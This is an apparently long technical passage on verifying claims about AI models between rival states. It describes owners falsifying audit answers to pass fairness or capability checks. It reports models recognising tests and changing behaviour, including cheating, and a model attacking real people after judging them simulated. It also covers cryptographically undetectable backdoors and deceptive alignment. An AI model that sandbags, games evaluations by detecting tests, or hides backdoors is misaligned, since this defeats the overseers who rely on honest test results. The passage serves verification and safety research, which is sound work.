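If A has only query access, B runs the machine and can change any answer before A sees it. Changing very few answers may be enough to pass an audit. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, consider an audit of 400 people in two equal groups. One changed decision moves a group's rate by half a percentage point, so an owner whose demographic parity gap is one point too large can pass by changing two answers. They also cite a 2025 Reuters report that Meta had monitored the searches Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, then run the same searches and deleted what it found, instead of checking advertisements systematically.

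B can do something similar. Suppose M solves 45% of the dangerous tasks. In a test of 2,950 tasks it would solve about 1,330, and B would have to spoil about 370 of those answers to lower the score to 32.5%. None of the spoiled answers would look suspicious, because a compliant model also fails most of the tasks.

The test therefore gives A one-sided evidence. If M solves 40% of the tasks, A can confidently reject B's claim, since B has no reason to make M look more capable than it is. If M solves 30%, A learns only that M can solve at least about 30% of them. Asking more questions makes that estimate more precise but doesn't show whether M could have scored higher.

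An auditor who already knows something about the right answers can sometimes catch a dishonest owner. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025) represents this knowledge as a set of models that the auditor would find plausible. The auditor rejects an owner whose answers break the rule or fall outside this set. The paper's first theorem shows that public knowledge gives no protection. An owner who knows the set can always choose answers that are both plausible and compliant, because the framework assumes that at least one plausible model complies.

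An auditor can do better by collecting a labelled dataset and keeping it secret. The auditor treats as plausible any model whose error on this dataset is below a threshold $\tau$. Geometrically, the plausible answers form a ball of radius $\tau$ around the auditor's labels, and the compliant answers form a plane at some distance from its centre. A cheating owner changes the model's answers just enough to reach the plane, and the auditor catches the owner if the changed answers fall outside the ball. The chance of detection is zero if the auditor's labels lie on the plane, rises with their distance from it, and reaches certainty when that distance equals $\tau$. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues derive the rates in between by assuming that every model in the ball is equally likely, which the auditor cannot confirm. They also assume that an honest owner's model is always inside the ball, which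 rules out false accusations.

The oblivious audit of 2026 hides from the model's owner which questions count. The owner answers a large set of candidate questions and sends the auditor a digest that prevents the owner from changing the answers later. The auditor then reads the answers to a small secret subset through private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for fetching a database entry without revealing which one. In outline, the auditor sends an encrypted request, the owner combines it with the whole database, and the result decrypts to the chosen entry. The owner has to decide which answers to falsify without knowing which ones count.

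Godinot and colleagues suppose that the auditor tries to catch false answers by including $k$ questions, called canaries, whose true answers it knows from another source. If the owner has altered a share $f$ of the audited answers, and fails to recognise each canary with probability $c$, the auditor detects the manipulation with probability $1-(1-cf)^k$. This is the spot-check formula, adjusted for canaries that the owner recognises and answers truthfully.

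An owner who does not know which people are in the audited subset has to falsify more answers to pass reliably, because the gap measured in a random sample varies by chance. Suppose about half of each group gets a favourable decision. In a random sample of 400 people, the measured gap typically differs by about five points from the gap in the full candidate set. An owner who is one point over the limit and wants to pass 95% of the time without knowing the sample has to lower the gap by about nine points. That means falsifying about 18 of the 400 audited answers, whereas an owner who knew the sample could falsify two. Falsifying 18 answers instead of two raises the chance of detection from 22% to 90% if there are 50 canaries that the owner cannot recognise, and from 12% to 68% if the owner recognises half of them.

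Both methods suit a company whose product the public can use, because an auditor can query the product as an ordinary customer and compare the answers with those given during the audit. A secret model has no ordinary customers, so A can't make this comparison. A may know the correct solution to every dangerous task, but it doesn't know which tasks M can solve, so nothing A knows would reveal a deliberate failure. A could ask why M fails tasks that a weaker public model solves, but B could anticipate this and have M match every public model, as the theorem about public knowledge predicts. Hiding the subset would force B to spoil answers throughout the candidate set, which would take more work but wouldn't make B more likely to be caught. To catch B, A needs a way to tie the answers to committed weights.

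### Models that recognise tests

Even if B passes on every answer unchanged, M may behave differently because it has detected that it is being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to oversee are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they anticipated. In one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was under evaluation, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese press account of the findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

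A model can suspect a test and still behave as it would anywhere else, so these figures do not show how misleading the tests are. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, state that such awareness has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations. The best example is a small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), which gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempts models to cheat. Adding a line that told the model it was in a benchmark of agent behaviour cut its cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

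Other evidence points the opposite way. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the evaluation made it do much better if the stated purpose was correct and much worse if it was wrong.

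A model may also do harm because it believes it is in a test. In an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation and found that the model frequently reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. This only partly explains the attacks, because the model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people.

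A therefore can't correct for recognition by adding a few points to M's test score, since the correction might have the wrong sign. Using tools that read a model's internal states, Anthropic found that awareness of being tested shaped a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of the size or direction of the resulting change in behaviour. With only query access, A could not even measure how often awareness of being tested shapes M's choices.

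Srivastava's first bound applies to recognition if the trigger is any sign that the situation is real. Such signs rarely appear in an unconvincing test but almost always appear in use, so $\varepsilon$ is close to 0 and $\delta$ is close to 1. If a model cheats 27 points more often in use, as peralice's figures would suggest, the expected error is at least about 7 points for any practical number of test questions. Repeating the test will not help, so A has to make it look more like use.

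If B lets A see M's reasoning, A might instead check it for signs that M has recognised the test, but this method is becoming less reliable. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although this is still hard to sustain over tens of thousands of words.

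To make tests more realistic, researchers at OpenAI took real conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, and had the new model continue them (*Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*). By their own summary, in a study of GPT-5.4 they looked at kinds of behaviour whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after release, and the simulation predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a baseline built from deliberately difficult prompts. The hardest case is a model that works with files, networks and other software, because the test has to imitate all of them. A would also depend on B to supply the conversations, and B could leave out those in which M does its most dangerous work.

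## Properties that stay hard to decide with the weights in hand

Suppose B gives A the weights. A can now run M on its own machines, read every weight and train M further, and B can no longer alter M's answers before they reach A. A can check an identity claim by rerunning the model and the score claim by sampling tasks as before. Having the weights helps much less with checking the absence claim. Computability theory, complexity theory and cryptography each limit what A can learn from the weights, and some of these limits apply to a model like M more directly than others.

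In principle, the weights could also spare A some of the sampling. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, want an algorithm that estimates a model's average behaviour from its structure instead of its answers. In *Competing with sampling*, however, ARC hopes at most to match sampling for networks in general.

### Rice's theorem

In 1951 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm can decide any non-trivial property of what arbitrary programs compute. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. The theorem covers properties of a program's behaviour, such as what it prints, but not properties of its text, such as how many lines it has.

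The proof relies on the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever finishes. Suppose A had a checker that could correctly determine whether any program would ever print instructions for a nerve agent. A could take any program P and write a new one that runs P silently and then, if P finishes, prints the instructions. The new program prints them if and only if P finishes, so the checker would solve the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

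Rice's theorem applies to programs that can use unlimited time and memory, which a fixed network cannot. M reads an input of limited length and produces each token in a fixed number of steps, so A could in principle try every input. Trying $10^{100}$ inputs would take too long, but that is a practical limit that doesn't follow from Rice's theorem. The theorem also doesn't prevent A from settling the question for M in particular, because it only rules out a single method that works for every program.

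The theorem matters again when M works as an agent. An agent's software calls the model repeatedly, and the model can write notes to a file, read them back, and run programs it has written. If the file can grow without limit, the model and its tools together form a general-purpose computer. No algorithm can then decide in every case whether such a system will ever take a forbidden action.

Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) prove in *Iterated Narrow Networks* that networks with only four units in each layer can carry out any computation when run in a loop, with each output becoming the next input. If the loop may run forever, no algorithm can decide in general whether it reaches a forbidden state. Limiting the number of rounds makes the question decidable, but not necessarily practical to answer. A limit of a trillion rounds takes only forty binary digits to write, and when limits are written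 in binary, the running time of any general method must grow faster than every polynomial in the length of the problem.

The loop keeps its data in the digits of exact numbers, which real chips would round. Real storage is also finite, so undecidability strictly holds only for an idealised agent. The result still gives A a practical reason to ask for rules with a short time limit. If a rule covers only an agent's first 1,000 steps, checking it is no harder in kind than checking a single answer.

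### Finding one bad input

Checking even a single answer is hard. Most of the theory concerns ReLU networks, whose units replace negative numbers with zero. The problem is to decide whether any input in an allowed region produces an output in a forbidden region, where linear inequalities define both regions.

This question belongs to NP, the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. A bad input can serve as the proof, since running the network on it once confirms that it is bad. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) uses a different proof, a list of which units are switched on. For a given list, the network is linear, and standard methods can quickly find a bad input that fits the list if one exists.

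The problem is also NP-complete, which means that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. A logic puzzle called 3-SAT shows why. Each variable in the puzzle is 0 (false) or 1 (true), and a solution must satisfy a list of conditions such as "$x_1$ is true, or $x_2$ is false, or $x_3$ is true". One ReLU unit can test this condition:

$$u = \max(0,\; x_2 - x_1 - x_3)$$

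The unit equals 1 when $x_1 = 0$, $x_2 = 1$ and $x_3 = 0$, the only combination that breaks the condition, and 0 for the other seven. With one such unit for each condition, the units sum to 0 exactly when the input solves the puzzle. Further units can exclude fractions, because $x - \max(0, 2x-1)$ is positive for every $x$ strictly between 0 and 1. If the agreement forbids the output that signals a solution, the network has a bad input exactly when the puzzle can be solved. In the worst case, every known method for solving such puzzles takes time that grows exponentially with the number of variables.

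*Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) repaired flaws in the original proofs of NP-completeness. Simpler networks are not easier to verify in the worst case. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that verification is already this hard with one hidden layer and one output. Bournez and colleagues prove the same for networks four units wide. With six units per layer, their result extends to the smooth functions that many modern networks use in place of ReLU, even if the verifier tolerates a small error. Rounding the weights can make verification harder. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) notes that verification is PSPACE-hard when the weights are rounded and the rules concern individual bits. PSPACE contains NP and is probably much larger.

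An absence claim is the opposite statement, that no bad input exists, and certifying it is coNP-complete. A single bad input is a short proof that the claim is false, but no known kind of short proof works for every true absence claim. If one existed, NP and coNP would be equal, which most complexity theorists doubt. B could therefore be honest and have unlimited computing power, yet still have no short proof that would convince A.

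### Why "can" is easier to show than "cannot"

To show that M can do something, one example is enough. To show that it cannot, A has to cover every input, and for a dangerous capability it also has to cover changes to the model. Anyone who holds the weights can fine-tune them, which means training them a little further on chosen examples. Let $R(W, C)$ be the set of weights that someone could reach from $W$ with at most $C$ operations of further training. With $b$ equal to 1 for a forbidden answer, as before, the two claims are

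$$\text{can:}\quad b(x, M_W(x)) = 1 \ \text{ for some } x$$

$$\text{cannot:}\quad b(x, M_{W'}(x)) = 0 \ \text{ for every } x \text{ and every } W' \in R(W, C)$$

The "cannot" claim needs careful drafting before anyone tries to verify it. If $C$ is large enough to train a dangerous model from scratch, the claim is false regardless of $M$, so the agreement has to limit $C$. The claim is also false for any model that can repeat text, because a user could paste in the instructions for a nerve agent and ask for a copy. The rule should therefore count only what $M$ adds to its input.

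This asymmetry makes some treaty rules much easier to check than others. If B has promised to share a model that solves at least 60% of a set of medical tasks, B will look for the prompts on which M performs best and give them to A. If the agreement forbids a model that solves more than 35% of the dangerous tasks, A has to look for those prompts itself, and if its search fails, that may only mean that A didn't search well enough.

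### What verification tools can handle

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and verification tools often do much better on particular networks. The best ones calculate, layer by layer, lower and upper bounds on each unit's value over the whole input region. If the bounds on the output rule out every forbidden value, the tool has proved the claim. If the bounds are too loose, the tool picks a unit that might be on or off and treats the two cases separately. Each split tightens the bounds, but $k$ undecided units can lead to $2^k$ cases.

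Researchers compare these tools in an annual competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winner settled 3,164 problems in the main track. It proved the property in 1,982 of them and found a counterexample in the rest. The test problems included these:

| Network | Number of weights | What the tool tries to prove |
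|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | Every point in a box around a sentence's 30 coordinates gets the right label |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | The advice obeys set rules over ranges of five flight measurements |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label stays the same if each pixel value changes by at most 1/255 |
| Large image classifier | 138 million | The label stays the same under small changes to between one and all 150,528 pixel values |

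With 70 billion weights, M would be about 500 times the size of the largest of these networks and nearly a million times the size of the vision transformers, whose design is closest to a language model's. The sentence classifier is less relevant than it sounds, because the proof doesn't cover the separate language model that turns each sentence into coordinates.

Most of these properties also concern only inputs close to one particular input, whereas an absence claim covers all inputs. Verification further requires writing each property as inequalities between numbers, and nobody knows how to do that for "working instructions for a nerve agent".

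The tools also fail on some small networks. In one test on image classifiers trained to be provably robust, the winning tool had 1,000 seconds for each problem and ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000. A state could use far more computing, but when each undecided unit doubles the number of cases, a million times as much computing covers only 20 more units. B could also deliberately make M harder to check. Some of the competition's problems came from a program that rewrites a network to make its properties harder to verify without changing its behavior.

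Under the competition's rules, a tool that reports a violation must supply an input that the organisers can run, but a tool that reports that a property holds need not supply a proof. The organisers describe requiring one as a longer-term goal. The missing proofs matter because the tools can contain software errors. The fourth-placed tool gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Rival states would need the proofs, since neither would accept a verdict from the other's software.

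### Backdoors that no test can find

Those tools look for any input that breaks a rule. A could instead look for signs of tampering, particularly a backdoor, which is a mechanism that someone plants in a model so that a trigger changes its behaviour. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, prove that a search for backdoors must fail in some cases. In their example, a bank buys a model for deciding on loans, and the seller keeps a secret key that lets them change a few digits of any application so that the model approves it.

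Their definition compares an honest training procedure with a dishonest one that produces both a model and a key. Let $h$ be a model from the honest procedure and $\tilde h$ one from the dishonest procedure. A test $T$ examines a model and outputs 1 if it suspects a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test, the difference

$$\big|\Pr[T(h) = 1] - \Pr[T(\tilde h) = 1]\big|$$

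shrinks faster than $1/n^k$ for every fixed $k$ as $n$ grows. Here $n$ is the security parameter, which sets how hard the underlying cryptography is to break. The backdoor is black-box undetectable if this holds for tests that only send inputs and read outputs. It is white-box undetectable if it holds even for tests that read the architecture and every weight.

The black-box theorem covers every kind of model and assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Cryptographers can turn any one-way function into a digital signature scheme, in which anyone can check a signature but only the holder of a secret key can produce one. In the backdoored model, each trigger contains a valid signature. To find an input on which the backdoored model and the original differ, A would have to forge a signature, which the assumption rules out. A might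 notice something suspicious by reading the weights, but still could not find an input that activates it.

The white-box theorem is narrower, covering two kinds of network with one hidden layer, whose first-layer weights are random and stay fixed during training. One kind applies cosines to the weighted sums (random Fourier features), and the other applies ReLU. For the cosine networks, the theorem assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard even for quantum computers. For the ReLU networks, it assumes that it is hard to find a faint pattern involving only a few of many noisy measurements, a problem called sparse PCA.

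For both kinds of network, the dishonest trainer follows the honest procedure except in how it generates the random numbers. Suppose A had an efficient detector for dishonestly trained models. Someone with a batch of numbers of unknown origin could run the rest of the training on them and give the resulting network to the detector. The result would show whether the numbers were generated honestly, which would solve the problem that the theorem assumes is hard. So if the assumption is right, no efficient detector exists. A has little reason to expect the lattice assumption to be wrong, because much of the cryptography designed to resist quantum computers depends on it.

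A might try to disable a backdoor by training M a little further. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that this can also fail. Every network has an equivalent of similar size, with one more layer, that standard gradient-based training leaves unchanged. A would notice that training had no effect, but the backdoor would remain.

### Which models the proofs cover

The white-box theorem of 2022 does not cover a model like M, which has many layers, all with learned weights. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that two features of the original networks made the proof easier. Their weights came from a known random distribution, which provides a standard for what a network without a backdoor looks like, and they had a single layer, so there was no need to track how a planted signal passes through later layers.

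In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) extended white-box undetectability to any training method, as long as the owner obfuscates the model afterwards. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it works as before but is very hard to understand. They assume one-way functions and a strong form of obfuscation called indistinguishability obfuscation, in which nobody can tell apart the obfuscated versions of two programs that behave identically. Their version for language models uses methods for hiding messages in ordinary text.

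Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical, and indistinguishability obfuscation is still far too slow to use in practice. Their theorem compares a backdoored obfuscated model with an honest obfuscated model. A could avoid this situation by refusing to approve any obfuscated model, although B might reply that it needs obfuscation to protect its methods.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, July 2026) gives a stronger kind of result for some deep networks. It constructs backdoors that even a verifier with unlimited computing power cannot reliably detect. The honest and backdoored models come from nearly the same probability distribution, so the weights contain almost no evidence of the backdoor. If the first layer compresses $n$ numbers into $m$, a detector's advantage is at most about $\sqrt{m/n}$, ignoring logarithmic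 factors, or roughly 10% for a hundredfold compression.

The theorem requires the first layer to be a fixed random compression, the later layers to neither stretch nor shrink differences between inputs too much, and the inputs to be whole numbers from a limited range. Ordinary language models do not meet the first condition because they learn their first layer. The backdoor only lets its holder find pairs of different inputs that the network treats as nearly identical. This could hide something from a filter but would not unlock a new skill.

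Bogdanov and colleagues also describe a weakness that Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn had pointed out to them in the 2022 lattice-based construction. The backdoor is undetectable, but it gives its owner no special power, because someone without the key can efficiently find changes to an input that work even better than those made with the key.

For the networks that companies train, the evidence is weaker. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* adapts the sparse PCA approach to trained image classifiers with many layers. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) also works with modern classifiers, but Bogdanov and colleagues describe its evidence that the backdoors resist defences as experimental. Nobody has proved that B could plant an undetectable backdoor in an ordinary, unobfuscated language model, and nobody has a detector guaranteed to find every backdoor. In *On the (In)feasibility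 of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) prove that no detector can work universally without some knowledge of the attacker, except in very small cases. They add that detectors can still succeed in particular settings, as several have.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

An undetectable backdoor may still be removable. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare removing a backdoor without detecting it to washing one's hands, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there are none.

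They illustrate the method with a program that adds numbers modulo $n$ but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute $x + y$, the user picks a random number $u$, has the program compute $x + u$ and $y - u$, and then has it add the two results, which cancels $u$. Each of the three calls is wrong with probability 15%, so all three are right at least 55% of the time. The user repeats this with new values of $u$ and takes the most common answer. An attacker who has corrupted the answer for one particular $x$ and $y$ gains nothing, because the user never asks about that pair directly.

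The method requires the correct answers to have a known structure, such as the rule that lets $u$ cancel. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that it works when the correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or a "Fourier-heavy" function, a class that includes shallow decision trees. They assume nothing about the suspect model and need only query access to it. Nobody knows of a comparable structure for the correct answers to questions about chemistry or computer code.

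Randomised smoothing, an older method that needs less structure, averages the model's answers over many slightly altered copies of an input. This works if the trigger is a small change and the defender knows how small. But an attacker who knows the size of the alterations can corrupt the model's answers across the whole neighbourhood of an input, so the average is wrong too.

These methods face a further difficulty when the owner is a state. They protect a user who fears the developer, like the bank in the example, but B is both the developer and the user, and it wants the backdoor to work. Even if A cleaned its own copy of M perfectly, B could keep using the original.

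### Catching a trigger in use

A defender might instead examine each input as it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues analyse this as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024). The attacker chooses a function $f$ that outputs yes or no. The attacker then receives a random trigger $x^*$ and produces a second function $f^*$ that differs from $f$ at $x^*$ but on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all inputs. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and has to tell which.

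If the defender has unlimited computing power, the result depends on the VC dimension $d$ of the family of functions. This is the largest number of inputs on which the family can produce every possible pattern of answers. Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender's best chance of winning is

$$\max\big(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\big)$$

where $\Theta(d\varepsilon)$ means a quantity proportional to $d\varepsilon$. The defender trains new models on small samples of the suspect model's answers and lets them vote on the input. The samples almost never contain a trigger, so the new models learn the normal behaviour. If their vote disagrees with the suspect model, the defender raises an alarm.

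Rare triggers are the easiest to catch here, although they are the hardest to find by sampling. For neural networks, $d$ is roughly the number of weights, so with 70 billion weights and a 64-bit password as the trigger, $d\varepsilon$ is about four billionths.

A cannot use this result against B, because the defender's general strategy takes exponential time and the result assumes a randomly chosen trigger. Christiano and colleagues prove that no fast strategy works for all programs of moderate size if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Fast defences do exist for simpler families, such as decision trees, which need an unusually long chain of questions to single out one rare input. The defender can therefore flag inputs that take a long path. The trigger must be random because, if the attacker picks it, as B would pick its own password, the defender may face two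 functions that differ on one input, with no way to tell which is the original. To use the defence, A would also need to see every input that B gives to M.

### Would ordinary training produce such a backdoor?

A model could also acquire hidden behaviour without anyone planting it. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes the risk that a model learns to behave well in training and badly when it sees signs that training is over. ARC thinks ordinary training is very unlikely to produce anything as precise as the cryptographic constructions, but considers looser obfuscation much more plausible, since researchers still cannot explain most of what happens inside trained networks.

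This gives some reassurance about accidental backdoors, but much less about ones that B could plant deliberately. ARC's other suggestion is more useful to A. In the theoretical constructions, a defender who knows the secret used to build the backdoor can find it easily, so A may be able to find a backdoor from a record of how the model was made, even if it can't be found from the weights alone. A would then need a training claim to support the absence claim, and the record would have to include the source of every random number.

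## Interactive proofs: checking a computation too large to repeat

B may have no short written proof that M never gives a forbidden answer, but it might still convince A in a conversation. In an interactive proof, a prover and a verifier exchange messages about a statement, and the verifier then accepts or rejects it. Under the standard definition, given in Thaler's *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge* (2023), completeness and soundness must each hold with probability at least 2/3, and soundness must hold even against a prover with unlimited computing power. The 2/3 is conventional, and repeating the proof can bring the probability close to 1. The verifier's running time may grow no faster than a fixed power of the statement's length.

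Interactive proofs are powerful because they combine randomness and interaction. If A's questions followed a fixed rule, B could predict them and write out the conversation in advance. A could then check the transcript alone, so the conversation could prove no more than an ordinary written proof. Randomness without interaction probably adds little. Thaler reports a widespread belief that any statement provable in a single message to a verifier who tosses coins also has an ordinary short proof. When A asks random questions one at a time, B has to commit to each answer before it learns the next question.

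A doesn't have to keep its questions secret after asking them. In the protocols below, every question is a random number that A sends openly. Two rival states could even draw the numbers in a public lottery that neither controls, as long as each draw takes place after B's previous message.

### The sum-check protocol

Most efficient interactive proofs rely on the sum-check protocol, which Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan devised around 1990. B uses it to prove the value of a sum that has too many terms for A to add up. A small example shows every step. All the arithmetic is modulo 97, so only the remainder after division by 97 counts. The polynomial is

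$$g(x,y) = 2x + xy + 3y$$

and B wants to prove the sum of its values when $x$ and $y$ are each 0 or 1. The four values are 0, 3, 2 and 6, so the sum is 11.

B states that the sum is 11. It then adds up over $y$ only, leaving the first variable open, and sends A the result:

$$s_1(X) = g(X,0) + g(X,1) = 5X + 3$$

A checks that the values at $X=0$ and $X=1$, which are 3 and 8, add up to 11. So far A knows only that B's two messages agree with each other. To test whether $5X+3$ is the right line, A picks a random number from 0 to 96, say 10, and sends it to B. The line gives 53 there, so B now has to show that $g(10,0)+g(10,1)=53$. This sum has half as many terms as the original. B leaves the second variable open and sends

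$$s_2(Y) = g(10,Y) = 20 + 13Y$$

A checks that 20 and 33 add up to 53 and picks a second random number, say 7. At 7, the line gives 111, which is 14 modulo 97. No sum is left to check, so A computes $g(10,7) = 20 + 70 + 21 = 111$ for itself, gets 14 as well, and accepts.

Now suppose B claims that the sum is 12. B can't send the true line $5X+3$ without being caught, because its two values add up to 11. B has to send a different line, such as $6X+3$, whose values 3 and 9 add up to 12. Two different lines meet in at most one point, and these two meet at $X=0$. If A picks 10, B has to defend the value 63, but the true value is 53. B can send $20+23Y$, which passes A's check because 20 and 43 add up to 63. At $Y=7$ this line gives 181, or 84 modulo 97. A computes $g(10,7)$, gets 14, and rejects.

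Whichever lines B sends, it escapes only if A happens to pick the point where a false line meets the true one. That has a probability of at most 1/97 in each of the two rounds, so A accepts a false sum with probability at most 2/97, or about 2%. For a polynomial with $v$ variables, each with degree at most $d$, and a number system $\mathbb{F}$ with $|\mathbb{F}|$ elements, the bound is

$$\frac{vd}{|\mathbb{F}|}$$

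A must also reject any message whose degree is too high, because a curve could cross the true line many times. Real systems use far more than 97 numbers. With $2^{124}$, the chance of error in this example would be less than one in $10^{37}$.

The protocol fails if B can predict the challenges. If B knew that the first one would be 10, it could send $56X+75$. Modulo 97, the values of this line at 0 and 1 add up to 12, as the false claim requires, and its value at 10 is 53, the true value. B could then answer honestly from then on, and A would accept the false sum.

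With only four terms, A would do better to add them up itself. With 50 variables, the sum has more than $10^{15}$ terms, but A reads only 50 short messages and evaluates the polynomial once.

### Proving that no input does something

The same protocol can prove absence claims. Replacing "$y$ and $z$" with $yz$, "$y$ or $z$" with $y+z-yz$, and "not $y$" with $1-y$ turns a logical formula into a polynomial. The polynomial equals 1 on 0/1 inputs that satisfy the formula and 0 on those that don't, so its sum over all 0/1 inputs is the number that satisfy the formula. If the formula expresses "this input gets a forbidden answer", the absence claim becomes the statement that the sum is 0, which B can prove by sum-check. The arithmetic is done modulo a prime $p$, which must be larger than the number of possible inputs because otherwise the sum would also be 0 if there were exactly $p$ bad inputs.

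Adi Shamir extended this method into one of the best-known theorems of complexity theory:

$$\mathsf{IP} = \mathsf{PSPACE}$$

IP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has an interactive proof. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's length, with no limit on time. An absence claim about a network of fixed size belongs to PSPACE if a program can recognise forbidden answers, because a computer could try each input in turn, reusing the same memory. The same holds for an agent with limited storage, however many steps it takes. Because IP and PSPACE are the same class, all such claims have interactive proofs when they are true, including those with no known short written proof.

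The drawback is how much work B must do. In the protocol for formulas, Thaler estimates that the verifier's work is roughly the length $S$ of the formula, but the prover's is about $S^2 \cdot 2^n$ for $n$ variables. For the 20-token inputs considered earlier, B would have to go through some $10^{100}$ cases. The lecture notes *The GKR Protocol and Its Efficient Implementation* (Thaler, 2017) conclude that nobody in the real world can act as the prover for large problems of this kind.

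A better protocol could not, in general, avoid this much computation. *Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2017) points out that a fast prover and a fast verifier together form a fast method for solving the problem. Most complexity theorists think that no such method exists for absence claims. B might get round this by knowing something useful about M that its weights don't readily reveal. For example, someone who multiplies two large primes can prove facts about the product that nobody else can, because they know its factors. B might likewise train M together with information that makes its safety easy to prove, but nobody knows how to do this for a large language model.

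### Checking a network layer by layer

Goldwasser and colleagues wanted proofs that an ordinary computer could produce, so they turned to computations that the prover can carry out. Their protocol, GKR, first published in 2008, suits an identity claim, where B says that M gave a certain output for a certain input and A wants to check this without rerunning M.

The protocol treats the network as a circuit, a series of layers in which every gate adds or multiplies two values from the layer before. It numbers the layers backwards, from the output at 0 to the input at $d$. It turns each layer's list of values into a polynomial called the list's multilinear extension. Each position in the list has a label made of 0s and 1s. The extension equals the listed value at each label and has degree at most one in every variable. The polynomial $g$ above is the extension of the list 0, 3, 2, 6.

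Changing a single number in a list changes its extension at almost every point. The extensions of two different lists of $2^k$ values agree on at most a fraction $k/|\mathbb{F}|$ of all points, so comparing them at one random point tests the whole layer. Thaler warns against confusing this with checking one random gate, which would nearly always miss a single false value among a billion.

Let $W_i$ be the extension for layer $i$. The function $\mathrm{add}_i(z,b,c)$ is 1 if gate $z$ adds the values at positions $b$ and $c$ of layer $i+1$, and 0 otherwise. The function $\mathrm{mult}_i$ does the same for multiplication, and both are extended to other points in the same way. The two layers are then related by

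$$W_i(z) = \sum_{b,c} \Big[\mathrm{add}_i(z,b,c)\big(W_{i+1}(b)+W_{i+1}(c)\big) + \mathrm{mult}_i(z,b,c)\,W_{i+1}(b)\,W_{i+1}(c)\Big]$$

The right-hand side is a sum over 0/1 labels, so sum-check applies to it. The protocol runs as follows:

1. B states the output. A evaluates the extension of the stated output at a random point, which gives a claim about one value of $W_0$.
2. A and B run sum-check on the formula above. To finish it, A needs the values of $W_1$ at two random points. A cannot compute them, so B states them.
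3. B sends a polynomial that describes $W_1$ along the line through those two points. A checks that it matches the two stated values, then picks a random point on the line. This leaves a claim about one value of $W_1$.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 for each layer until only a claim about the input layer is left.

If B's stated output is false, B must make another false claim in each round unless a random challenge happens to favour it. The final false claim is about the input layer, and A can check it directly if A knows the inputs.

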